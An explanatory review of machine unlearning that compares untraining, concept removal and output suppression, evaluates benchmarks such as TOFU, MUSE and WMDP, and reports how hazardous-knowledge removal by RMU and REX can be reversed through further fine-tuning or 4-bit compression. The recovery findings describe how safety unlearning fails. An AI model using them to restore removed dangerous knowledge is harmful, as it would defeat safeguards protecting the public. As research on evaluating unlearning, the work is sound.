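Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" in 2015. Much of the early research responded to the GDPR's right to erasure, which lets people ask a company to delete their personal data. Deleting a record from a database doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Retraining the model without the record would remove its influence, but this takes too much computation to repeat for every request, so researchers look for more efficient ways to turn the existing model into something like a retrained one.

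Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, made "something like" precise, and Triantafillou and colleagues restate their definition for a forget set. Let A be the training method, D the full dataset, S the forget set, and U the method that changes the trained model. U achieves (ε, δ)-untraining if, for every D and S and any set R of possible models:

Pr[A(D without S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

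Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D without S) ∈ R] + δ

The form comes from differential privacy. Together, the two lines require any result to be about as likely after untraining as after retraining. If 20% of retrained models can recite some passage, then with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, between 18.1% and 22.1% of untrained models should be able to recite it, so a method that makes every model refuse to recite it would fail.

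A model that has undergone untraining can still do well on the forget set, because a model retrained without that data might do well on it too. Untraining an ordinary photograph of a cat changes almost nothing, while untraining the only photograph of a hairless cat probably makes the model worse at other hairless cats too.

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that a method with access to only the trained model and the forget set cannot always match a retrained model. For example, a program might learn an exam's pass mark by taking the lowest score among students who passed. It learns 50 from the scores 50, 52 and 80, and also from 50, 75 and 80. If the student who scored 50 asks for deletion, retraining gives 52 in the first case and 75 in the second. A method given only the learned mark and the deleted score can't determine which of the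 two is correct.

The program could avoid this by storing more scores in advance. Radić and colleagues show that, for simple learners of this kind, supporting the deletion of up to m records requires storing roughly m times as much information, or more. A model built to forget on request may therefore have to memorize more than an ordinary one, unless the developer keeps the training data.

Even perfect retraining can harm someone's privacy. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a published median. Suppose five people earn $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000, so the median is $50,000. When the highest earner asks for deletion, four salaries remain, and a program that takes the lower of the two middle values publishes $40,000. This reveals the salary of someone who did not request deletion.

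### Concept removal

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that reversing training and reversing learning need different words, because training and learning are different things. They use "untraining" for reversing training and would keep "unlearning" for reversing learning, which is concept removal.

Their definition uses a larger set, S_full, which contains every example of the concept in the training data. The forget set S is a representative part of it. U achieves concept removal if its result, U(A(D), S, D), is statistically indistinguishable from:

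A(D without S_full)

The reference model has never trained on any example of the concept, but U receives only the examples in S. U therefore has to generalize from them, much as a model generalizes from its training data.

#### Ten documents out of 500

Suppose a model's training data includes 500 documents that explain a laboratory method, and the developer puts ten of them in the forget set. The developer tests the model with four-option questions about the method, on which guessing gives 25%. The scores here are invented:

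| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 90% |
| Retrained without the ten documents | 88% |
| Retrained without all 500 | 25% |

If unlearning lowers the model's score to 88%, it has reached the target for untraining on this test, because a model can learn the method nearly as well from the other 490 documents as from all 500. For concept removal, 88% is a failure, because a model that had never seen the method would score 25%. Lowering the score to 25% would achieve concept removal but fail at untraining, since it would remove knowledge that the model could have gained from the other 490 documents.

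The two claims also need different evidence. An unchanged model would be only two points from the untraining target, so these questions can barely distinguish a good untraining method from no method. Checking whether the model can still recite the ten documents would be a better test. The questions are more useful for testing concept removal, where an unchanged model would miss the target by 65 points.

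Experiments on real data show the same gap. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes models with harmful manipulations in 1% of their training data. Even when researchers identified 80% of the manipulated examples and retrained without them, the remaining 20% were enough to preserve the harmful effects. In *Distributional Unlearning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025) deleted photographs of cats from a standard image collection. Halving accuracy on cats required deleting 80% of the cat photographs at random, or 50% when they were chosen carefully.

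If the forget set contains all 500 documents, the two aims are the same.

### Models trained with differential privacy

To untrain one record from a differentially private model, the algorithm U can return the model unchanged, because the privacy guarantee already limits the record's effect. This meets the definition with the same ε and δ.

The guarantee gets weaker as the forget set grows. *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (2021) uses the standard result that the ε for k records is k times the ε for one. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.1 for one document and 2.7 for ten. For 500 documents it is about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

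Meanwhile, the model may have learned the laboratory method very well from what the 500 documents have in common. If it scores 90%, concept removal has to lower the score to 25%, a large change even though the model hardly depended on any one document.

### Output suppression

Unlike untraining and concept removal, output suppression has no reference model, because the developer decides what the model shouldn't say. Bogen and colleagues describe two ways to suppress outputs. The developer can change the model, for instance by training it further to refuse certain questions, or leave it unchanged and add something around it, such as a filter on its outputs.

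A filter that blocked every question about the laboratory method would lower the score to 0%, below both reference models, because a blocked answer is never correct. The weights would not change. But if the developer only wanted to keep the method from users, and nobody got around the filter, it would have succeeded.

Bogen and colleagues separate removal from suppression because neither guarantees the other. A filter can suppress outputs while leaving the knowledge in the weights. A model retrained without some material may still produce something like it, as with the image generator that could draw Mickey Mouse without having trained on any official pictures of him.

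Suppression can even require a company to keep the information. A filter has to recognize Mickey Mouse to block him. Facebook once asked people to upload intimate images of themselves that others might share without their consent, so that it could find and remove copies.

Researchers sometimes classify the same unlearning method differently. Gradient ascent, a common technique, runs training in reverse on the forget set to make those texts less likely. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of unlearning by Jie Ren and colleagues (not the memorization survey with the same short title), sorts methods by what their designers intended and lists gradient ascent under removal. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) sorts methods mainly by what they aim to change and classifies gradient ascent as suppression, because it mostly changes how likely certain outputs are. Ren and colleagues also note growing evidence that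 many methods meant for removal actually work as suppression.

### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues would also reserve "machine unlearning" for a single aim, but a different one from the aim Triantafillou and colleagues chose. They want it to mean untraining, which is matching a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. Privacy researchers still commonly use the term this way. For example, *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) defines exact machine unlearning as producing the same distribution of models as retraining.

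| Aim | Triantafillou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues | Bogen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untraining | Untraining | Machine unlearning | Removal |
| Concept removal | Unlearning | Suppression, editing or another name, depending on the method | Mostly a task for suppression |
| Output suppression | Outside their scope | Suppression, refusal or filtering | Suppression |

If a developer announced that it had "unlearned" the ten documents but its model still scored 88%, it would be using the word correctly in the second column's sense but not in the first's.

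Yoon and colleagues mainly argue that the other aims depend on policy. A developer that wants its model to forget Stephen King has to decide whether that covers his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film versions. If the model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, perhaps it should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. Developers can't answer such questions from the training data, whereas a listed forget set and a retrained model give them a fixed standard.

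They add that this standard covers more than recitation. Suppose a company trained a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission, and the model became better at mathematics in general. Refusing to answer the original problems would not undo that improvement. A properly untrained model would have to lose whatever improvement a model retrained without the solutions would lack, even though nobody wants a model that is worse at mathematics.

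#### The case for a broad meaning

In ordinary speech, a model has forgotten something when it no longer says it, and all three aims fit that description to some degree. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that exposure is the main risk in many products, so keeping private data or dangerous instructions from users may be enough. Methods that do this also don't require the training data, which outsiders working on a finished model rarely have.

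The law offers some support too. Bogen and colleagues recount a 2019 case about the right to be forgotten, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to hide certain search results from users in the EU. The ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. If hiding a result can satisfy a right to be forgotten, then suppression seems to have something to do with forgetting. But a person who objects that a company trained on their data without consent may care about removal and not mind what the model can infer from other people's data.

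The word "unlearning" is also used too widely to restrict easily to one meaning. Bogen and colleagues found 428 unlearning papers posted on one preprint server between January and early December 2024, more than in all earlier years combined. They chose a definition loose enough to cover them. One compromise is to add a qualifier, as in "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues object that such labels don't make clear whether they describe a method's input or its output. Yoon and colleagues would accept qualifiers if each one came with a stated guarantee and a standard of comparison.

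That condition seems more important than the choice of word. A broad meaning of "unlearning" does little harm when a developer says which model, if any, it is trying to match. It misleads people when a company deletes a few documents or adds a filter and lets them believe the knowledge is gone.

### Concepts without a list of examples

The definition of concept removal depends on S_full, but in practice nobody may be able to list everything in that set. Ten documents about growing one type of cell could be examples of that procedure, of growing cells in general, or of laboratory biology as a whole. Each reading gives a different S_full and a different reference model. Many developers also apply unlearning to models that someone else trained, so they may not know whether even the forget set was in the training data.

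Some knowledge isn't in any single document. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, one text says that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though neither text alone states this.

Allouah and colleagues propose a definition that needs no retrained reference model. A developer starts with samples of an unwanted kind of data and of a kind worth keeping, then deletes text until the edited dataset meets two conditions:

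KL(unwanted ‖ edited) ≥ a

KL(wanted ‖ edited) ≤ b

KL divergence measures the average number of extra bits needed to encode examples of the first kind with a code designed for the second. So a code designed for the edited data must be inefficient for the unwanted kind but efficient for the wanted kind. This gives the developer a measurable target, but the developer still has to choose a and b and find the text to delete. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026), which develops the same idea, acknowledges that identifying all the samples from an unwanted domain may be difficult.

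For very general abilities, there may be no distinct set of training examples to list. Image-recognition models, for example, can learn to detect edges (the boundaries between light and dark areas) from almost any photograph. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that such an ability may have no natural S_full and leave it outside their definition. Skill at planning experiments may be similar, since a model could learn it from papers in almost any science. A hazard evaluator checking whether a developer had removed that skill would then have no obvious retrained model to compare with.

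## Evidence for and against unlearning claims

A developer may claim that its model has unlearned a person's records, a benchmark, a laboratory method or a novel. Evidence that strongly supports one of these claims can barely support another, because each field compares the changed model with something different.

### What each field has to show

A privacy claim means that the model is close to one that never trained on the person's records. The best evidence for it comes from the training process. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Bogen and colleagues describe ways to organize training in advance so that a deletion requires less retraining but has the same guarantee as retraining from scratch. Developers can't apply these methods to a model already trained in the usual way, so they have to retrain it in full or use an approximation and test the result.

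The test needs several retrained models, because training is partly random. Suppose five models retrained without a woman's records name her employer correctly 3% to 7% of the time, since they can sometimes guess it from her profession and town. An unlearned model that does so 5% of the time looks like one that was never trained on her records, while one that does so 30% of the time still depends on them. A model that never names the employer also fails the test, and that unusual result could reveal that she asked for deletion.

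The developer also has to decide what to leave out of the retrained models. Cooper, Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's photographs covers only pictures of that person alone, or also family photographs and pictures with the person in the background. Each answer gives a different set of retrained models to compare against.

For a benchmark, the changed model's score should match its score on new questions of equal difficulty. Suppose a model scores 85% on a well-known mathematics test and 80% on new problems, and the developer then tries to remove the test questions:

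| Old test afterwards | New problems afterwards | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | The advantage from exposure has gone |
| 60% | 80% | The method suppresses answers to the old questions |
| 70% | 70% | The advantage has gone, and so has some mathematical ability |

With about 1,300 old questions and 1,200 new ones, chance alone can easily produce a three-point gap, so this test would miss a small remaining advantage. It would also miss shallow generalization, so a claim about general mathematical ability needs a related benchmark as well.

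A claim that a model has unlearned hazardous knowledge has to hold after release, when other people may train the model further, compress it or connect it to a search engine. A low score at release is therefore weak evidence for the claim.

In copyright, the model has to stop producing protected expression. Researchers can search for long verbatim matches automatically, but someone has to read a retelling to judge whether it copies too much. If a court treats the weights as a copy, as the Munich court has, the developer also has to remove the work from the weights.

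Retraining a model without a plaintiff's work can produce misleading evidence in a lawsuit. Cooper, Bogen and colleagues consider a developer that does this, still gets similar output, and argues that the work was not the cause. This argument fails if other copies or adaptations of the work remained in the training data. A plaintiff might argue that the work was the cause because the output changed after it was removed, but outputs can also change between two training runs on identical data.

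### TOFU and its invented authors

Researchers can seldom afford a retrained reference model for a large language model. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, got around this by inventing the knowledge to be forgotten. Their benchmark, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, contains 200 made-up authors with 20 questions and answers about each. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes how researchers use it:

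1. Fine-tune a model on all 4,000 questions and answers.
2. Apply an unlearning method to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the original model on the remaining authors only. This is the reference model.
4. Compare the two.

TOFU has two main measures. The first, model utility, combines scores on questions about real authors, world facts and the remaining invented authors. The second, forget quality, measures how closely the changed model resembles the reference model on the forgotten questions. For each of these questions, TOFU calculates a truth ratio, which compares the probability the model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to a correct one. A statistical test then compares the two models' truth ratios. If the p-value is above 0.05, TOFU counts the models as indistinguishable.

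Forget quality is a suitable measure of untraining because it compares the unlearned model with the right reference, a model trained without the forget set. In TOFU it is also a suitable measure of concept removal, because the forget set contains everything the model ever read about the chosen authors, which is rarely true of real forget sets.

None of the methods that Maini and colleagues tried unlearned effectively. Some later methods scored much better, and *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 when its method removed 1% of the authors. It also found that competing methods could forget too much on the larger forget sets. Their answers were mostly nonsense, so they had much less in common with the correct answers than the retrained model's did.

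#### Passing without removing anything

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models, so it matters what a passing score shows. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that never changes the model's weights. Separate software checks whether a user's question resembles the material to be forgotten. If it does, the software shifts the model's activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next) away from a direction associated with that material. Otherwise, the model runs as usual.

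When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, this method reached a forget quality of 0.77 on a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.92 on a 3-billion-parameter model. Both are far above the threshold of 0.05, although Turani and colleagues say that the forgotten content is still in the weights. A high forget quality therefore doesn't show that content was removed from the weights, but the metric does detect cruder suppression. When the researchers replaced the shift in activations with an instruction to refuse, the smaller model's forget quality was only 0.003, because the instruction barely changed the probability of the correct answers.

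The small forget set also makes the test easy to pass. Removing 1% of the authors gives the test only 40 questions to compare, so the two models' distributions can differ by about 30 percentage points at their widest gap before it detects a difference at the 0.05 level. With 5% of the authors, or 200 questions, the limit is about 14 points. On that larger set, the smaller model's forget quality fell to 0.0014.

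### MUSE and its real texts

*MUSE* (2024) uses news articles and the Harry Potter books instead of invented facts. The name stands for Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation. Three of its six criteria concern what the model has forgotten:

| Criterion | What researchers check | Aim it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| No verbatim memorization | Whether the model continues a forgotten text word for word | Untraining, or stopping verbatim copying |
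| No knowledge memorization | Whether the model answers questions about the text's content | Concept removal |
| No privacy leakage | Whether membership inference reveals that the text was in the training data | Untraining |

The other three cover performance on other material, larger forget sets and repeated removal requests.

For the knowledge test, GPT-4 reads an excerpt and writes a question that can't be answered from common knowledge, with a short answer copied from the excerpt. A model retrained without the excerpt might still answer correctly from other sources, such as another newspaper's report of the same event, so a correct answer doesn't show that untraining failed.

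Triantafillou and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, which involves membership inference. An attack may fail to detect that the forget set was in the training data even though the model still knows the subject from other documents. In that case, the method has passed a test of untraining but has not removed the concept. They argue that researchers shouldn't require every unlearning method to meet all of MUSE's criteria.

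They also discuss a finding that models changed by gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse, stopped producing the exact text but could still produce paraphrases with the same content. That might be good enough for a factual news article, where copyright protects little beyond the wording, but it would be a failure for a laboratory method.

Whether a model appears to have unlearned the Harry Potter books depends heavily on the test. Zhu and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of the series and measured the result with multiple-choice questions. Training the model to forget computer-written textbook chapters about Harry Potter worked better than using excerpts from the novels. Forgetting the chapters can't be untraining, because they were newly written and not in the training data. A lower score on the questions also doesn't show that the model has stopped reciting the novels.

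### How RMU works

Many hazard studies use a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, their set of proxy questions about dangerous knowledge. RMU makes the model's activations useless when it processes text on the dangerous subject:

1. The developer chooses one of the model's early layers and a random direction, u.
2. The model processes dangerous text, and the developer measures how far the layer's activations are from a fixed point in that direction, c × u.
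3. The model processes ordinary text, and the developer measures how far the activations have moved from the original model's.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the weights of a few layers to reduce both distances.

The quantity it reduces is:

loss = average of ‖h(t) − c × u‖² over dangerous text + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over ordinary text

Here h(t) is the changed model's activation for a token t, h₀(t) is the original model's, and α sets how strongly the method protects ordinary text. As the first term shrinks, all dangerous text produces nearly the same meaningless activations, which give the later layers little information about what the text says.

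This formula does not refer to a model that never learned the subject. Such a model would treat a virology paper as unfamiliar text, while RMU turns the model's internal representation of the paper into noise. RMU also changes very little of the model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Qwen3.5 and changed only three of the model's 40 layers, so whatever the other 37 had stored was still there. The score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, while the score on the general benchmark MMLU stayed at 82.4%.

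### Whether the knowledge comes back

In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge or only makes it harder to reach. They applied unlearning methods to a set of facts, retrained the models on some of those facts, and asked about the others. The facts gave no clues to one another, so a model that had lost the remaining facts could not have worked them out from the retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, accuracy on the remaining facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

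They also found that unlearning may look more robust in tests when the model learned the facts in a short extra round of fine-tuning. Models learn about TOFU's invented authors this way, so a good TOFU result may not carry over to facts learned in main training.

Jin and colleagues measured whether knowledge returned without any retraining on the dangerous subject. They fine-tuned models on 250 million tokens of general instructions and answers, having taken out the life-science material. These are the scores on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing gives 25%:

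| Model | Original | After RMU | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

The same training raised the original models' scores by about one point at most, so it evidently taught them little biology. The best explanation is that most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights and RMU had made it hard to use.

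A retraining test can disprove a claim of removal more easily than it can prove one. If the knowledge returns after training that couldn't have taught it, it was still in the weights, but if it doesn't return, longer or different training might still bring it back. The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' Deep Ignorance study set a better standard, because they still lacked much of the dangerous knowledge even after training on that subject.

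Fine-tuning can test copyright claims in the same way. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuning on one novelist's books led models to reproduce long passages by other writers. A model that no longer recites a novel in ordinary use may therefore still contain it.

### Compression to 4 bits

People often compress a model before using it so that it needs less memory. One common format rounds each weight to one of the 16 values that 4 bits can represent. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) examines whether unlearning lasts through this rounding.

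They attribute the problem to the small size of the changes, which many unlearning methods spread over billions of weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest rounding values are about 0.00084 apart, while a typical change is on the order of 0.000001. A weight that moves from 0.010000 to 0.010001 will usually round to the same value as it did before unlearning.

This explanation is probably too simple. A few weights lie so close to a rounding boundary that a tiny change pushes them across it, and each of those moves by a full step. Compression therefore replaces many small changes with a few large ones, which may preserve part of the unlearning.

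Sadhu and colleagues measured how compression affected six existing unlearning methods on two models and WMDP's three subjects, for 36 comparisons. In 33 of them, compression raised the score by 5 points or less, and in some it lowered the score. The largest increase came with SimNPO, a method that trains a model to treat forget-set text as a bad answer. SimNPO had lowered Qwen-3-8B's cybersecurity score from 53.7% to 27.0%, and compression raised it to 40.3%, recovering about half of the loss. An earlier study by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues had reported recovery of up to 83%.

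Some methods kept their low scores because they had badly damaged the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, SimNPO lowered the biology score from 76.3% to 25.0%, and compression did not change that score. However, the MMLU score had also fallen, from 60.3% to 29.5%. A developer that reported only the biology score would make this look like a success.

Sadhu and colleagues' own method looks for the parts of the model that matter most for the dangerous answers, changes only about 3% of the weights, and enlarges any change too small to survive the rounding done in compression. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the biology score to 43.0%, and to 39.0% after compression. MMLU fell by only 3 points. But on Qwen-3-8B the biology score was still 58.1% after compression, so the method is more reliable at keeping removed knowledge from returning than at removing all of it.

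Surviving compression is not by itself evidence that an unlearning method removed anything. The method by Turani and colleagues also survives it, because the method changes no weights and so leaves nothing for rounding to reverse.

### Moving knowledge into removable parts

In October 2026, Jin and colleagues proposed REX, a more structural approach that works on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5 has 256 experts per layer and uses eight at a time.

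1. The developer adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from those that dangerous text uses more than ordinary text does. It also weakens the experts it copied.
2. The developer trains the model on both kinds of text. Dangerous text changes only the new experts, and ordinary text changes only the old ones. The router learns to send each kind of text to its own experts.
3. The developer takes the new experts out and applies a light round of RMU to what is left.

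On Qwen3.5, removing the experts lowered the biology score from 81.8% to 62.9%, and RMU then lowered it to 32.4%. Removing the experts, the step that gives the method its name, therefore accounted for less than half of the drop. It still helped, because the same RMU treatment lowered the original model's score only to 41.6%. Putting the experts back raised the score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so a company could give approved users the complete model and the public the reduced one.

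A control experiment on Intern-S2 suggests that the new experts held much of the knowledge. Removing them lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen old experts left it at about 79%.

#### Who does the further training

Jin and colleagues emphasize how well the removal lasts. After 250 million tokens of further training, REX's biology score on Qwen3.5 had risen only to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for RMU. But in that test they put the removed experts back before training and took them out again afterwards. A developer can do this, but someone who downloads the public model can't, because it doesn't include those experts.

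They also trained the reduced model directly, which is closer to what an outsider would do. Its score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, reversing 60% of the original loss. This result is still better than RMU alone, but much weaker than the one in the paper's abstract.

It is also unclear whether 32.4% was the right target. Some WMDP questions are easy to guess from their options, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored about 40% on the full set of biology questions. A score well below 40% may mean the treatment made the model worse at using clues in the options, in addition to any knowledge it removed.

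#### Losses in neighbouring subjects

Most of MMLU has nothing to do with biology, so its overall score can hide a large loss in a few subjects. Jin and colleagues reported its ten biology and health subjects separately:

| Model | Biology and health: before | After REX | After further training | Other subjects: before | After REX | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 81.7% | 79.0% | 79.7% |
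| Intern-S2 | 88.7% | 68.2% | 76.8% | 84.4% | 83.2% | 83.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5% | 59.8% | 66.5% | 73.1% | 70.3% | 71.2% |

Qwen3.5 lost 20 points in biology and health, but its overall score fell by only 5.2 because those subjects make up 15% of the questions. The abstract gives an overall drop of less than 3 points because it compares the reduced model with the enlarged one instead of the original. Removing cybersecurity knowledge also lowered scores in four computer science subjects by 15 to 23 points.

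RMU alone did much less damage on Intern-S2, where the biology and health score stayed at 85.8%. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that RMU only suppressed the answers to WMDP. The results on Gemma 4 fit that reading, since RMU lowered the biology and health score to 60.4% and less of the dangerous knowledge came back. With three models, this is only weak evidence that lasting removal damages more neighbouring knowledge.

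The size of the loss also depends on the model. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, RMU lowered college medicine scores by 13.5 points on Mistral 7B but by only 5.8 on Llama 3 8B, although Llama 3's score on the dangerous questions ended slightly lower. Determining how much of the loss was unavoidable would require a reference model that had never been trained on the dangerous material.

### Why removal spills over

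Neighbouring subjects share facts and vocabulary, so unlearning one can be expected to cause some loss in the others. Studies of how models memorize suggest that memorization and generalization can use the same parts of a network, which could also cause loss.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small models from scratch to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 5% of the training sums. A model can learn a wrong answer such as 3536 + 4028 = 6108 only by memorizing it. Early in training, the models gave the correct answers even to the mislabeled sums. Later they memorized the wrong answers, while still adding new numbers almost perfectly.

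The model started to work out the correct sum and then replaced the result with the memorized one. Du and colleagues read off the first digit that the model favoured at each layer. Near the middle of the network, this was the correct digit for about half of the memorized sums, but by the final layer it was nearly always the memorized one.

A second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer a new question of this kind, a model first has to identify the mentor. Recalling a memorized wrong answer doesn't require this step. But when Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the model's activations, the model also got worse at producing memorized answers, though less so than reasoned ones, which showed that its memorization relied partly on the reasoning.

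Removing memorized content need not damage general ability. In the addition model, Du and colleagues replaced the activations of the upper layers with those from an earlier version that had not yet memorized the wrong answers. Most of the memorization disappeared, and accuracy on new sums hardly changed. But a developer seldom has a saved version from just before its model memorized a particular text. The models were also tiny, with four or eight layers, and memorizing a wrong sum is very different from memorizing a page of a novel.

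Merullo and colleagues partly separated recitation from reasoning in larger models by removing the parts of the weights that matter least for the average text. A part that stores one passage matters a great deal for that passage but hardly at all for other text, so changing it makes the average loss curve only gently. The loss curves sharply for parts that nearly all text depends on. Removing the low-curvature parts reduced recitation, even of passages that nobody had listed, and left logical reasoning largely intact. Arithmetic and recall of facts got worse, although the models could still use facts given in the prompt.

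These results are more encouraging for privacy and copyright than for hazard work. Developers can try to stop recitation by targeting parts of the model that do little else, but removing a laboratory method means removing general knowledge that the model also needs for ordinary biology.

### Claims and the evidence for them

No test of a finished model can prove that unlearning has removed all hazardous knowledge or every copy of a work from the weights. Apart from retraining, the evidence listed for such claims is strong but not conclusive.

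| Field | Claim | Reference model | Sufficient evidence | Evidence often mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The person's records no longer influence the model | Models retrained without the records and any duplicates | Proof of retraining, or behaviour within the range of several retrained models | The chatbot refuses to discuss the person |
| Benchmarks | Exposure no longer raises the score | A model trained without the test questions or their semantic duplicates | Equal scores on the old test and on new questions of equal difficulty, plus a related benchmark for broader claims | The model can't recite the test questions |
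| Hazards | The model can't provide the dangerous method | A model trained without any material on the subject | Ability close to the reference model's, even after further training and compression and with search tools connected | A low WMDP score straight after unlearning |
| Copyright, outputs | The model no longer reproduces the novel | A model trained without the novel, its quotations and its adaptations | No more extraction than from comparable unseen books, and no protected expression in retellings | A low score on quiz questions about the plot |
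| Copyright, weights | The model no longer contains the novel | The same as for outputs | Retraining without the novel, or no recovery of its text even after fine-tuning | A filter blocks the text |
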